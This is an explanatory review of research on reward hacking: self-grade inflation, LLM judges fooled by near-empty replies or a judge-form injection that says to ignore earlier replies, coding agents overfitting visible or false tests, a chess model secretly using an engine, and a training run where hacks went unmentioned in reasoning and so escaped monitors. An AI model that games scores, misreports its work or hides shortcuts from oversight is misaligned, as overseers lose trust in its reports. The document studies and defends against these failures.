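The inflated essay scores lasted only as long as the conversation. If training rewards a model based on the grades it gives itself, the inflation can become part of the model's weights. Africa and Ting (2026) tested this with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* Wireheading means getting reward by tampering with how it is measured instead of doing the task.

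Suppose each output consists of a text y and a self-grade g between 0 and 1, and the reward is g. The quality of y then affects the reward only through g. If honest grades average at most r < 1, a model that always gives itself 1 receives at least 1 − r more reward per output, on average, than one that grades honestly, whatever it writes. For example, if honest grades average 0.2, the average gain is 0.8 per output.

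Africa and Ting trained the models on three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and one-sentence summaries of news articles. Each run lasted 500 rounds and used one of three arrangements. In the table below, grade inflation is the average self-grade minus the average accuracy.

| Arrangement | Does the model grade itself? | What sets the reward? | Grade inflation on summaries |
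|---|---|---|---|
| Control | no | external score | none to measure |
| Honest | yes | external score | about 0.55 |
| Selfgrade | yes | the self-grade | about 0.92 |

The Honest and Selfgrade arrangements used the same prompts, so the difference in results shows the effect of letting the grade set the reward. When Llama trained on summaries under Selfgrade, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. Under Control, its accuracy was about 0.20.

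The inflation figures for summaries are hard to interpret on their own because "accuracy" here means a ROUGE score. A good summary can use different words from the reference, so a fair grader might give 0.8 to a summary with a ROUGE score of 0.2. Some of the 0.55 in the Honest arrangement may therefore come from the mismatch between the two scales rather than from overconfidence. The increase from 0.55 to 0.92 is better evidence, although part of it probably comes from worse summaries rather than higher grades.

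Models inflated their grades less on tasks with clear answers. Inflation on film reviews was about 0.20 when the self-grade set the reward. It was close to zero or negative on both film reviews and arithmetic when an external score set the reward. A model can learn a task while inflating its grades, as Mistral did on arithmetic, reaching an accuracy of 0.75.

Decoupling means still asking the model for a grade but no longer using that grade as the reward. This removed the incentive to inflate grades and much of the inflation. Africa and Ting warn that it may not be enough for more capable models. If a model recognizes that people use its grades to decide whether to deploy it, it could have a reason to inflate them even without a direct reward.

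### Answers that praise themselves

In Africa and Ting's experiment, the model could raise its reward by choosing a higher number. Zhong (2026) largely removed that option in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*. Zhong had Qwen3.5-2B state what reward from 0 to 9 each of its answers deserved, without giving it criteria, and used that number as the answer's reward. The rating itself earned credit only for being a valid number, so training rewarded answers that led the model to give high ratings but did not directly reward the high ratings.

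Zhong ran the experiment 60 times, with 600 training steps per run. At each step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of four prompts, and training made the better-rated answers more likely. In half of the runs, the rating request also included a note that the model was being trained and could use the rating to shape itself.

By the end of their runs, some models claimed to have feelings, some professed loyalty to the Party, and some produced a jumble of hyphenated words. Another output was "Here is a complete and well-structured draft and a full Band 10/10", with no draft included. As in the false report "Fixed. It now counts only the lines with errors", the model claimed the work was complete, but here it also gave the work a grade.

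These outputs show that training on self-grades can produce text that merely describes itself as successful. But the evidence is limited. Zhong describes the work as "mostly a toy project" and did not test most of the design choices separately. The model is very small, and most of the prompts were moral dilemmas or questions about the model itself. Few such questions have a right answer, so the experiment can't show how far self-grades would drift from the truth on a task like the log file one. Even before training, the model tended to rate itself highly. Of its 248 ratings, 71 named a single number, and 42 of those numbers were 9.

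Self-praise did not work on a stronger judge in an earlier experiment. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) submitted "null models", programs that return the same text whatever the question, to the benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0. There, a version of GPT-4 compares each reply with a reference model's and picks the better one. Replies containing only self-praise won less than 1% of comparisons. One of these replies listed criteria such as accuracy and relevance with a check mark beside each.

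A different constant reply had a win rate of 76.8% after a correction for length. It imitated the form that the judge had to fill in. It contained an instruction to ignore the replies above, followed by a fake task, "Output nothing", and two empty replies to that task. The judge then compared the two blanks and usually chose the first. Zheng and colleagues raised the win rate to 86.5% by adding a string of odd-looking text that they found by automated search. The best verified real model at the time had a win rate of 57.5%.

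The two results on self-praise may differ because the GPT-4 judge always had a real answer to compare with, while Qwen3.5-2B rated one answer at a time. Qwen3.5-2B is also much smaller, and its training could search for whatever phrasing worked. Imitating the judge's form is a deliberate attack, and a model is unlikely to write anything like it when given an ordinary correction prompt.

### Replies that contain almost nothing

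Much more ordinary phrases can also fool a judge. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that they discovered this when a training run failed. They were training a model on questions with known answers, using Qwen2.5-72B to judge each reply against the correct answer. The judge kept marking the model's replies correct even after they had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens and consisted of openings such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step."

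Zhao and colleagues then gave ten such replies, including a blank space and single punctuation marks, to a range of judges. The judges had the question and the correct answer, so they did not have to solve anything. The table below shows how often the judges marked the replies correct on a set of general factual and common-sense questions.

| Judge | "Let's solve this problem step by step." | Average of ten replies | Most successful reply |
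|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 59.8% | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 57.0% | 55.0% | 73.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 70.5% | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 23.8% | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.4% | 9.0% | 15.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 2.2% | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.1% | 0.7% | 4.1% |

"Let's solve this problem step by step" states an intention without acting on it, much like "I'll run this again with a filter for error lines." A judge that accepts the first might also accept a reply that describes a correction without making it, since that reply at least mentions the right tool. The two strongest judges in the table rarely accepted any of these replies on this set, though o1 accepted "Thought process:" in 10.8% of cases on a different set. All of these judges are old by current standards, so the table is better evidence that the failure exists than of how common it is now.

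Using a larger judge did not reliably help, since Qwen2.5-72B was fooled far more often than Qwen2.5-7B. Asking judges to reason before their verdict, or taking a majority vote, did not reliably help either. Removing the question from the judge's prompt helped substantially, and training helped most. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each and labeled it incorrect. They then trained judges on these examples alongside 160,000 ordinary ones. The new judges accepted almost none of the ten replies and still judged normal answers well.

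### More convincing but not more correct

A judge that rejects empty replies can still accept a complete answer that is wrong. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* describes how training on self-grades can make this worse, because a model that is confidently wrong may reward its own mistake and so become more likely to repeat it.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) measured this with Qwen3 models and grade-school math problems. For each training question, a model wrote four answers and judged them without seeing the correct answer. Training then made the accepted answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely. A separate program compared the final answers with the correct ones, but neither the judge nor the training used the results.

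After two rounds, the 4-billion-parameter model accepted 93.8% of its answers on the test set as correct, up from 71.6%. Its true accuracy was 20.2%, compared with 20.9% before training.

After the first round of training, wrong answers were more likely to pass a fixed judge. When Zhou applied the original, untrained judge to a subset of the answers, it accepted 65% of the wrong ones written before training and 89% of those written after that round. The later wrong answers it accepted tended to be shorter than before, with a clean structure and faulty arithmetic. Rewarding exact matches with the correct answer instead, with no other changes, raised accuracy by three points without inflating the judge's scores.

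#### How accuracy limits the gap

The gap between the judge's pass rate and the true accuracy depends on how many answers are wrong in the first place. Let a be the proportion of answers that are right, t the proportion of right answers that the judge accepts, and f the proportion of wrong answers that it accepts. The pass rate is

p = a × t + (1 − a) × f.

Subtracting a from both sides gives the gap:

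p − a = (1 − a) × f − a × (1 − t).

The judge's overestimate is the wrong answers it accepts minus the right answers it rejects. The overestimate is largest when the judge accepts everything, so that f and t are both 1. Therefore

p − a ≤ 1 − a.

In Zhou's figures from before training, 209 out of 1,000 answers were right. The judge accepted 96.4% of those (about 201) and 65.1% of the 791 wrong answers (about 515). Its pass rate was therefore 71.6%, which is 50.7 points above the true accuracy of 20.9%. If the judge had accepted every answer, the gap would have been 79.1 points. Training raised the gap to 73.5 points.

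| Model and task | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics without reasoning | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics without reasoning | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics with reasoning | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points |
| Qwen3-4B, factual questions | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points |

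No experiment could break the bound, which Zhou calls falsifiable, because a pass rate can't exceed 100%. In the experiments, the gap came very close to the bound when accuracy was low. On the factual questions the gap was negative, meaning the judge rejected more right answers than it accepted wrong ones.

Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the models answer without writing out their reasoning. A current model that solves nearly all such problems would give few wrong answers for its own judge to accept. But correction prompts usually follow a failure, and a model is probably less accurate on tasks it has already failed once, so its self-grades would be least reliable on the tasks where a correction loop uses them most.

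Inflation did not always occur, even at low accuracy. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma 3 12B, it appeared in three of five runs. Llama 3.1 8B, which graded its own answers more strictly from the start, showed a weaker effect.

### Other judges accept the same errors

If inflated scores came only from a model favoring its own work, a different model would make a better grader. Zhou tested whether other judges would accept the 4B model's wrong answers.

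| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After one round of training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the writer) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma must all accept | 44% | 55% |

Every judge became easier to fool, although training had targeted only the 4B model's own judgments. Llama changed least, so using a different grader helps somewhat, but a panel of three unrelated models still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. When such a panel provided the reward, the share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%.

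Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, also found that judging models favored stories from their own model family only slightly. Stories have no correct answer, so this result concerns taste more than shared mistakes. Still, it also suggests that a model's preference for its own family is too small to explain inflation on the scale that Zhou measured.

Zhou's explanation is that all these judges score how plausible an answer looks. A wrong answer that looks plausible to one judge probably looks plausible to the others. Requiring more judges to agree reduces errors only to the extent that the judges make different mistakes.

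### Solving the problem before grading it

The 4B model accepted most of its own wrong answers, even though it could solve 93% of the problems when it worked on them independently as a judge. This complicates the hypothesis in *Competence, Not Accuracy* that a judge without a correct answer grades by solving the task again, because this judge apparently did not use its ability to solve the problems when shown an answer.

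Zhou tested this by changing the judge's instructions. When told to recompute the answer and reject the candidate if uncertain, the judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. When it had to write "My answer:" and its own solution before comparing the two, it accepted only 1.2%. The judge could see the candidate answer in both cases. Hiding the candidate until the judge had solved the problem worked about as well, and the judge still accepted 97% of right answers.

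A judge that solves the problem independently and accepts only an exact match can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself. Its rate of accepting wrong answers therefore can't exceed its own error rate on those problems, which is 7% for a judge that solves 93% of them. Under the recompute instruction, the judge accepted 71.9% of wrong answers, far above that limit, which implies that the candidate answer was influencing its supposedly independent solution.

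The conditions favored the judge, because the writer had to answer without reasoning and got only about a fifth of the problems right, while the same model could work them out when acting as the judge. In an ordinary correction loop, the writer's answer is usually already the best it can produce, so a judge with the same abilities may well repeat the mistake. Committing to an answer first makes the judge use the model's existing knowledge but can't add to it.

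Zhou also tried programs, which are closer to the log file example. Qwen3-1.7B, with normal reasoning and no extra training, solved about 30% of 120 recent coding problems. When it judged its own programs, it accepted 44.5% of those that failed the hidden tests. Gemma 3 12B accepted 60.0% of the same failing programs, and Qwen3-8B accepted 25.7%. About one failing program in six was accepted by all three models, 2.4 times as many as if their mistakes had been independent.

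When Qwen3-8B wrote its own program before judging, the gap disappeared for single programs and shrank when the model chose the best of 16. In the best-of-16 test, the same step slightly widened the gap for Qwen3-1.7B, most of whose own solutions were wrong.

Programs also lack the single final answer that makes exact matching possible in arithmetic. On the log file task, a judge that first wrote `grep -c error app.log` could reasonably reject `wc -l app.log`. But it would still have to determine whether the `awk` command does the same thing as the `grep` command, which it can't do by comparing their text.

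## How selection and training turn a scoring error into reward hacking

Suppose a researcher asks a model for one correction to the log file command, gets the narration `I should run grep with -c to count error lines in app.log`, and then scores it with token F1. The score of 0.50 is too high, but this is a measurement error that didn't affect the output. The model would have written the same sentence under any scorer, and the narration may come from habit or lack of skill. If the researcher instead samples 16 corrections and keeps the one with the highest score, or trains the model to write more outputs like it, the score affects which outputs people get.

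### The dispute over the name

Researchers disagree about which of these cases to call reward hacking. Under the definition by Skalse and colleagues, the F1 scorer is hackable even if no model ever exploits it. Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, instead use "reward gaming" for cases where training leads a model to produce poor outputs that earn high rewards and share some undesirable pattern. They avoid "reward hacking" because that term also covers tampering, in which a system changes the reward itself, for example by running code that rewrites it. A narrated correction involves no tampering, since the formula works as its designer wrote it.

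*Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) raises a different objection, that a model may simply have read an ambiguous task differently from its designer. Hoang repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra plays chess against a strong program. The prompt said the test measured "your ability" and that only a win would score. The model used a chess engine available on the same machine in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one, and never disclosed that it had done so.

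Hoang then added a file defining "your own ability" as what the model can work out through its own knowledge and reasoning. The file did not mention engines. The model read it, stopped using the engine and lost all five games. Replacing "your ability" with "your own reasoning" in the prompt had almost the same effect, and the model used the engine in one of ten games. Hoang found this wording by trying 41 variants, but the ten games were new, so choosing the best variant does not alone explain the result. He concludes that failing to infer an unstated rule is different from knowingly breaking one.

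In a reply to Hoang, Brendan Long objects that users can't try dozens of wordings to find one that works, because using a system safely requires knowing in advance that it will do what they intend. Their positions are compatible because Hoang asks whether the model knowingly cheated, while Long asks whether anyone can rely on it. A correction prompt can be ambiguous in the same way. A user who writes "that counted every line" has not said whether the reply should be a command or an explanation.

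### Changing only the scorer

To test whether the scorer affects the narration rate, researchers can change only the scorer and keep the model, prompts and sampling settings the same. This test doesn't depend on what the model understood. For selection, they need only one set of stored samples and two ways of choosing among them. For training, they need separate runs from the same starting model, preferably several with each scorer, because runs vary by chance.

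Comparing training on word overlap with training on an execution check is not quite enough to show that the overlap score encourages narration, because the execution check may make narration rarer by teaching the model to write better commands. A third run, in which every output gets the same score, provides a baseline. If narration is more common after training on overlap than in the baseline, the overlap score caused the increase. If it is equally common, habit or lack of skill is the better explanation. Zhou's experiment with self-judged mathematics came close to this design, because replacing the model's own verdicts with exact matches removed the inflation.

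Hoang's chess experiment changed the instructions but kept the scoring rule the same. Under some wordings the model didn't use the engine, so the reward for winning was not always enough to make it do so. The experiment doesn't show whether the model would have used the engine if winning had not been rewarded.

### How selection multiplies a rare narration

In best-of-N selection, a program samples N outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. Let q be the probability that a sample is a narration, and suppose that narrations score higher than anything else the model writes. The program then returns a narration whenever the batch contains at least one, which has probability

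1 − (1 − q)^N.

If 5% of samples are narrations, best-of-16 selection returns one 56% of the time, because the chance that a batch contains none is 0.95^16, or about 44%. This is true even if the other 95% are all the working `awk` command, which has an F1 of only 0.22. A program that ran the 16 outputs and checked the results would return a narration only if none of them worked.

Selection does much less harm if the model sometimes writes a command that the scorer recognizes. Let h be the probability that a sample scores higher than a narration. The program returns a narration only if the batch contains a narration and nothing better, which has probability

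(1 − h)^N − (1 − h − q)^N.

The last column below assumes that one sample in ten is exactly the hidden answer, `grep -c error app.log`.

| Samples | Narration returned if nothing scores higher | Narration returned if 10% of samples match the hidden answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 19% | 13% |
| 16 | 56% | 11% |
| 64 | 96% | 0.1% |

A larger batch therefore helps on tasks where the model can find the expected answer and hurts on tasks where it can't, which probably include many that need a correction prompt.

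### How training multiplies it

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022), in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, Pang and colleagues, and many later researchers have used a penalty based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Write π₀(y) for the original model's probability of producing output y, and π(y) for the trained model's. Training tries to maximize

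average score − β × KL,

where KL is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the trained model's outputs. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

At the maximum, the quantity score(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) must be the same for every output. If it were higher for one output than for another, moving a little probability from the lower to the higher would improve the total. Setting the two quantities equal for outputs a and b, and rearranging, gives

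π(a)/π(b) = π₀(a)/π₀(b) × exp((score(a) − score(b))/β).

Training therefore multiplies the odds of one output against another by exp(score difference / β). Suppose the original model writes the narration 5% of the time and repeats its failed attempt the other 95%. Their F1 scores are 0.50 and 2/7 (about 0.29), a difference of about 0.214. With β = 0.05, the exponent is about 4.29, so the odds of the narration against the failed attempt rise by a factor of about 73, from 1:19 to about 3.8:1. The narration's share rises from 5% to about 79%. With a stronger penalty, the share would rise less, to 31% at β = 0.1 and 13% at β = 0.2.

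Both outputs in that example are useless, so the user loses nothing when one replaces the other. The outcome is worse if the original model sometimes gets the task right in an unexpected way.

| Output | F1 | Share before training | Share after training, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working `awk` command | 0.22 | 20% | 1% |
| Repeated first attempt | 0.29 | 75% | 17% |
| Narrated correction | 0.50 | 5% | 82% |

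As the share of working commands falls from one in five to about one in eighty, the average F1 rises from 0.28 to 0.46, so a chart of the training reward would show steady improvement.

The formula describes the best possible result of training, which a real run may not reach. Suppose, in the two-output example, that the model also wrote `grep -c error app.log` once in a million attempts. That command has a perfect F1, and by the formula its share should grow to about 26%. But a run that draws 16 samples per batch would produce it about once every 62,500 batches, and training can't reward an output that is never sampled. More than half of those batches would contain a narration.

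### What happened when researchers trained on imperfect scores

Ramamurthy and colleagues released a software library for training text generators on almost any score, including the overlap formulas ROUGE and BLEU. They knew a model might exploit a single formula, so they evaluated each task with several measures. For summaries of news articles, these included BLEU, several versions of ROUGE, a check of factual consistency and a measure based on embeddings.

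Combining metrics helps only if they fail in different ways. For example, adding BLEU to token F1 would lower the log file narration's score, but adding ROUGE-L would not.

In a film-review task that rewarded positive sentiment, Ramamurthy and colleagues found that models easily reached high rewards without the KL penalty, but their text became less natural. With the penalty, training could balance reward and naturalness. Overall, they found that reinforcement learning generally matched human preferences better than training on example texts, in both automatic and human evaluations.

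#### A rare error that took over

Pang and colleagues showed how a tiny flaw in a scorer can dominate training. They used Sudoku because a program can check whether a completed grid is valid. A small model received the first part of a grid and had to fill in the rest. Its reward came from a classifier trained on a million grids, half of them labeled valid. The researchers deliberately labeled 500 invalid grids (0.05% of the total) as valid and made these the only grids that ended in 7.

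The classifier was 99.3% accurate on new grids of the same kind, but it accepted all 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7 that the researchers tried. A model trained only to imitate the supposedly valid examples completed 74.7% of grids correctly. With reinforcement learning, the average reward rose above 0.8 and about 85% of the grids ended in 7, but the share of valid grids never reached 15%.

Only 0.1% of the grids labeled valid ended in 7. If the model started at about that rate, training raised the odds of the pattern more than 5,000-fold. Pang and colleagues chose the β that gave the highest reward in order to demonstrate the problem. They think a somewhat larger β would probably improve the true result, but in some of their experiments even a large β did not remove the bad pattern.

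The same thing happened in Chinese-to-English translation, where nobody had planted an error. The scorer rated individual words and had been trained on mistakes that expert annotators had marked. It gave an ellipsis ("...") a nearly perfect score every time, and by the end of training more than three quarters of the model's translations contained one.

High accuracy on ordinary examples is weak evidence of accuracy in such cases, because the test data may contain almost no examples of the pattern that training finds. Pang and colleagues also cite a 2022 study of simulated tasks, such as traffic control, in which more capable agents were better at exploiting flawed rewards and received lower true rewards.

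#### One sentence that met all eight requirements

The closest parallel to narration comes from *ACTG-ARL*, in which Hu, McKenna and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write artificial biology abstracts that other researchers could use instead of private text. Each request listed eight features, such as the research area, the organism and the experimental method. A second model identified the same eight features from each abstract, and the reward was the share that matched the request.

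The reward rose during training, but the outputs stopped resembling real abstracts, which average about 300 tokens. In one case the model wrote a single sentence about memory and synapses in fruit fly larvae. The sentence matched all eight features but only summarized what an abstract might be about. The log file narration gets its score in a similar way, since it names every part of the command but is not itself a command.

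Hu and colleagues fixed the problem by combining reinforcement learning with continued training on good examples, which was weighted heavily at first and gradually less. This kept most of the improvement in following requests, and the outputs still resembled real abstracts.

The researchers selected the good examples by best-of-N, using the same rubric that the model had exploited. This probably worked because the model rarely wrote one-sentence abstracts before reinforcement learning. If 5% of its samples had been one-sentence abstracts and these had scored highest, best-of-16 selection would have chosen them for more than half of the practice set.

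#### Coding agents that improve only the visible score

Running the code doesn't remove the problem if the agent improves its program against one set of tests but users care about another. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026) examined thousands of attempts by three leading models to speed up or improve programs over many steps. The agents could see their results on public tasks but not on a hidden set.

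The score improved on the public tasks but not on the hidden ones in 73.8% of attempts to optimize code for graphics processors and 46.8% of attempts at a set of algorithmic problems. This rate grew with the number of steps, from 26.4% after 10 to 57.8% after 100. Asking the agent to criticize its own work reduced the rate on graphics processor code by 17 to 19 percentage points in some cases, but had no consistent effect on the algorithmic problems and sometimes raised it.

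These percentages count every improvement that failed to carry over, whether the agent sincerely tuned the program to the cases it could see or wrote a trick for them. The increase with more steps is better evidence that the visible score was driving the changes, although real gains may also be harder to make in later steps.

### Training a model to correct itself

A reward based on correct answers can still fail to teach correction. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* describes how models learned to leave their answers unchanged. The researchers first trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on examples of revision. When these included pairs in which both answers were right, the model scored 55.0% on both its first and second attempts at a set of mathematics problems, and no answer went from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

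Reinforcement learning produced a similar result. The researchers rewarded only the second answer, expecting the model to become better at revising. Both answers improved, but the gap between them did not grow, and the model soon stopped changing most of its answers. On the training problems, the model can earn the reward equally well by learning to fix its mistakes or by learning to give the best possible first answer and then repeat it. Only the first strategy lets it correct an error on a new problem.

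Their method, SCoRe, discourages repetition in two stages. In the first, it rewards the second answer and uses a strong KL penalty to keep the first answer close to what the original model would have written. The model can then raise its reward mainly by revising. In the second stage, it rewards both answers and adds a bonus for progress,

bonus = α × (r₂ − r₁),

where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive number, ideally above 1. The table shows the totals for α = 2, a value chosen here for illustration.

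| First answer | Second answer | Total without bonus | Total with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 2 | 2 |
| wrong | right | 1 | 3 |
| wrong | wrong | 0 | 0 |
| right | wrong | 1 | −1 |

The bonus rewards the model for correcting a wrong answer and penalizes it for spoiling a right one. But a wrong answer followed by a right one now scores higher than two right answers, so a model could hack the reward by getting its first attempt wrong on purpose. That doesn't seem to have happened, since first-attempt accuracy rose from 52.6% to 60.0%.

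The first stage and the bonus both contributed to the final gain of 4.4 points between attempts. The gain was 2.2 points without the first stage and 2.6 without the bonus. A model trained only to answer once scored 2.4 points lower on its second attempt than on its first.

SCoRe helped more with programs. After SCoRe training, Gemini 1.0 Pro's accuracy on HumanEval rose from 52.4% on its first attempt to 64.6% on its second. Before training, it rose from 53.7% to 56.7%. Training on example repairs instead raised the model's accuracy at fixing another model's programs from 47.3% to 59.8%, but when it revised its own programs, its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%. A test that supplies the broken program can therefore miss a model's failure to correct its own programs.

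The unchanged answers count as reward hacking only in a loose sense, because the reward measured correctness accurately and the models did become more accurate. But the reward gave no extra credit for the skill the researchers wanted.

### Learning to trust wrong feedback

Models can also learn to satisfy the feedback in a correction prompt instead of solving the task. In *Bridging Online and Offline RL*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained two 8-billion-parameter models to revise programs over several turns. After each attempt, the model saw one visible test that its program had failed. The reward depended mainly on the share of tests passed, with extra credit for improving on earlier programs. The method, called COBALT, raised the share of LiveCodeBench problems solved by the eighth revision from 22.7% to 31.7% for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and from 32.3% to 38.5% for Qwen3.

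The researchers then swapped the expected outputs of two visible tests in each of 184 problems, so that no correct program could pass either test. They counted a revision as hacking if the model had just seen one of these false tests and changed its program to pass it, while still passing all the genuine visible tests.

| Model | Hacking revisions before training | After training | After training that included false tests |
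|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B version) | 61 | 196 | 119 |
| Qwen3 8B | 229 | 855 | 85 |

Training on correct feedback roughly tripled the count for one model and nearly quadrupled it for the other. Qwen3 wrote the false answer directly into the program 73 times before training and 435 times after. In other cases, the models changed the program's logic to fit the false test or began solving a different problem from the one requested.

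Part of the increase may come from greater skill, because a revision counted only if it passed all the genuine visible tests, and a better programmer does that more often. But revising also made the trained Qwen3 model's results worse. It solved 47.0% of the sabotaged problems on its first attempt and only 41.4% by the last revision. When its training had also included false tests, it improved from 47.7% to 50.5%, but its score on LiveCodeBench was slightly lower.

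Larger commercial models had the same weakness. OpenAI's GPT-5 made 879 hacking revisions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 698. GPT-5's revisions came from only 30 problems because it kept adjusting its program to the latest message. It satisfied a false test, undid the change when a genuine test failed, and then repeated both steps.

Hoang's objection has some force here too, because a programmer would normally assume that a failing test is right. But these tests contradicted the problem statement, and Chen and colleagues wanted to train a model to detect the contradiction. The false tests in training worked because the reward still came from genuine tests. Following the false feedback lowered the reward, so training encouraged the model to check the feedback against the problem statement.

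### Penalizing the words instead of the shortcut

A penalty, like a reward, can act on a description. Google safety researchers Dragan and Popa (2026) gave an example in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* of why the company does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning. In one small training run, which was not part of any released model, Google had a penalty for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied it to the model's written reasoning.

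According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the reasoning used 61% fewer terms associated with reward hacking over the course of training, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. Over the same period, the share of hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The 61% fall therefore reflects less talk about shortcuts, not fewer shortcuts. If hacks rose by 26%, as the signs of hacking did, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to about 46. Someone monitoring only the reasoning would have seen an apparent improvement while the model's behavior got worse.

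Google also described a comparable run in which the scorer could not see the model's reasoning. The model mentioned hacking about as often at the end of that run as at the start. Comparing the two runs is close to the test of changing only the scorer, and the mentions did change with what the scorer could see. Both runs were small, so the size of the effect could differ in a larger model.

### Tools that accept malformed calls

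Software that silently repairs a model's mistakes may also affect what training rewards. In *Better Models*, Ronacher (2026) noticed that two new Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, sometimes added invented fields to calls to a file-editing tool in Pi, a program for running coding agents. Older Claude models did not. In the calls Ronacher inspected, the text to replace and its replacement were exactly right, but Pi rejected the calls because of extra fields such as "requireUnique" or "notes".

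A simple request to edit a file never triggered the failure, but about 20% of Opus 4.8's calls failed when Ronacher continued one user's long session. Removing the model's earlier reasoning from the session halved the failure rate. The failures disappeared in a strict mode that seems to prevent the model from writing any field the tool does not define.

Ronacher hypothesizes that the models learned this habit from a tool that tolerates errors. Anthropic's coding program, Claude Code, accepts several names for the same field, repairs some broken text and drops fields it doesn't recognize. If Anthropic trains its models in a similar environment, a slightly malformed call still completes the task and earns the full reward, so training does little to discourage the mistake. The model then makes the same mistake with a stricter tool.

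Nobody outside Anthropic can check this hypothesis, because the company has not published its training environments. Ronacher inferred Claude Code's behavior from its distributed code and did not train any models. The hypothesis explains why the mistake could survive training, but not fully why it appeared only in newer models. Ronacher suggests that newer models have become strongly adapted to Claude Code's own editing tool, which has an optional extra field, and that they invent a name for such a field when a different tool lacks one.

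Researchers could test the hypothesis directly by training two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with a forgiving tool and one with a strict tool. They could also include corrections typed as ordinary text. If the forgiving tool found the command in "Use `grep -c error app.log` instead" and ran it, the model would earn the full reward and have no reason to leave out the surrounding words. A shell given the whole sentence would reject it.

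## Checks that separate a working correction from a described one

A program that scores corrections can extract the command from the reply, parse it, run it and test the result. It should measure the command's similarity to a reference answer only after these checks, if at all. A similarity score alone can rank the narrated correction of the log file command above the working `awk` command, but it does much less harm when used only to rank outputs that already work.

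### Finding the command in the reply

Extraction mainly helps smaller models. When Westenfelder and colleagues kept only the first code block from each reply, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's accuracy more than doubled, but GPT-4o's barely changed (74% to 73%), presumably because GPT-4o already replied with bare commands.

The extraction rule can pick the wrong text. For example, a reply might say "`wc -l` counts every line. Use `grep -c error app.log` instead." A program that takes the first piece of marked code gets `wc -l`, which is part of the failed command. Running every candidate and keeping the best is also flawed, because it gives wordy replies extra guesses. It is safer to ask for the final command in one marked place and fail any reply that has no command or more than one there.

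Skipping extraction can be dangerous because most shells run text between backquotes as a command before they run the rest of the line. Given the whole reply above, a shell would run the quoted `wc -l` and `grep` commands before reporting errors in the English around them. If the reply had quoted a command that deletes files, the shell would have deleted them.

The software should also count replies with no command separately from replies with a wrong command. The number with no command is a rough measure of how often the model describes a fix instead of making one.

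### Parsing

A parser checks whether text follows a language's grammar without running the text. The narration `I should run grep with -c to count error lines in app.log` is a syntax error at its second word in Python but valid in a shell, where a command can be any program name followed by any arguments. The shell reads the sentence as a program called "I" with eleven arguments. All four outputs in the log file example parse as shell commands. "I'll run this again with a filter for error lines" fails only because the shell treats the apostrophe as an unclosed quotation mark.

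Tool calls have a similar gap. Agent software often requires a call to be valid JSON with certain fields, but the "command" field can hold any text, so a call with the narration in that field still meets the requirement.

### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding applies the grammar while the model writes. Before each token, the software works out which tokens could still lead to a valid output, sets the probability of all others to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1. If A is the set of allowed tokens, the new probability of an allowed token t is

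P′(t) = P(t) / (sum of P(u) over all u in A).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model would start its correction with "I" 90% of the time, `wc` 7%, `grep` 2% and `awk` 1%. If the software allows it to start only with the name of a shell program, "I" disappears and the others rise to 70%, 20% and 10%. The model can no longer narrate a fix, but it now usually starts with `wc`, the program that gave the wrong count, because the constraint adds no information about which program is right.

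Westenfelder and colleagues limited the start of each output to a list of shell programs and left the rest free, because they had found that models mostly go wrong at the first word. In Llama 3.1 8B, the first token of the correct command was on average about 10,000 times less probable than the tokens after it, so a model that chose the right program usually got the options right too.

| Model | Accuracy without constraint | With constrained first word | With code block extracted instead |
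|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 12% | 19% | 32% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 17% | 39% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46% | 51% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 21% | 6% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 26% | 6% | 58% |
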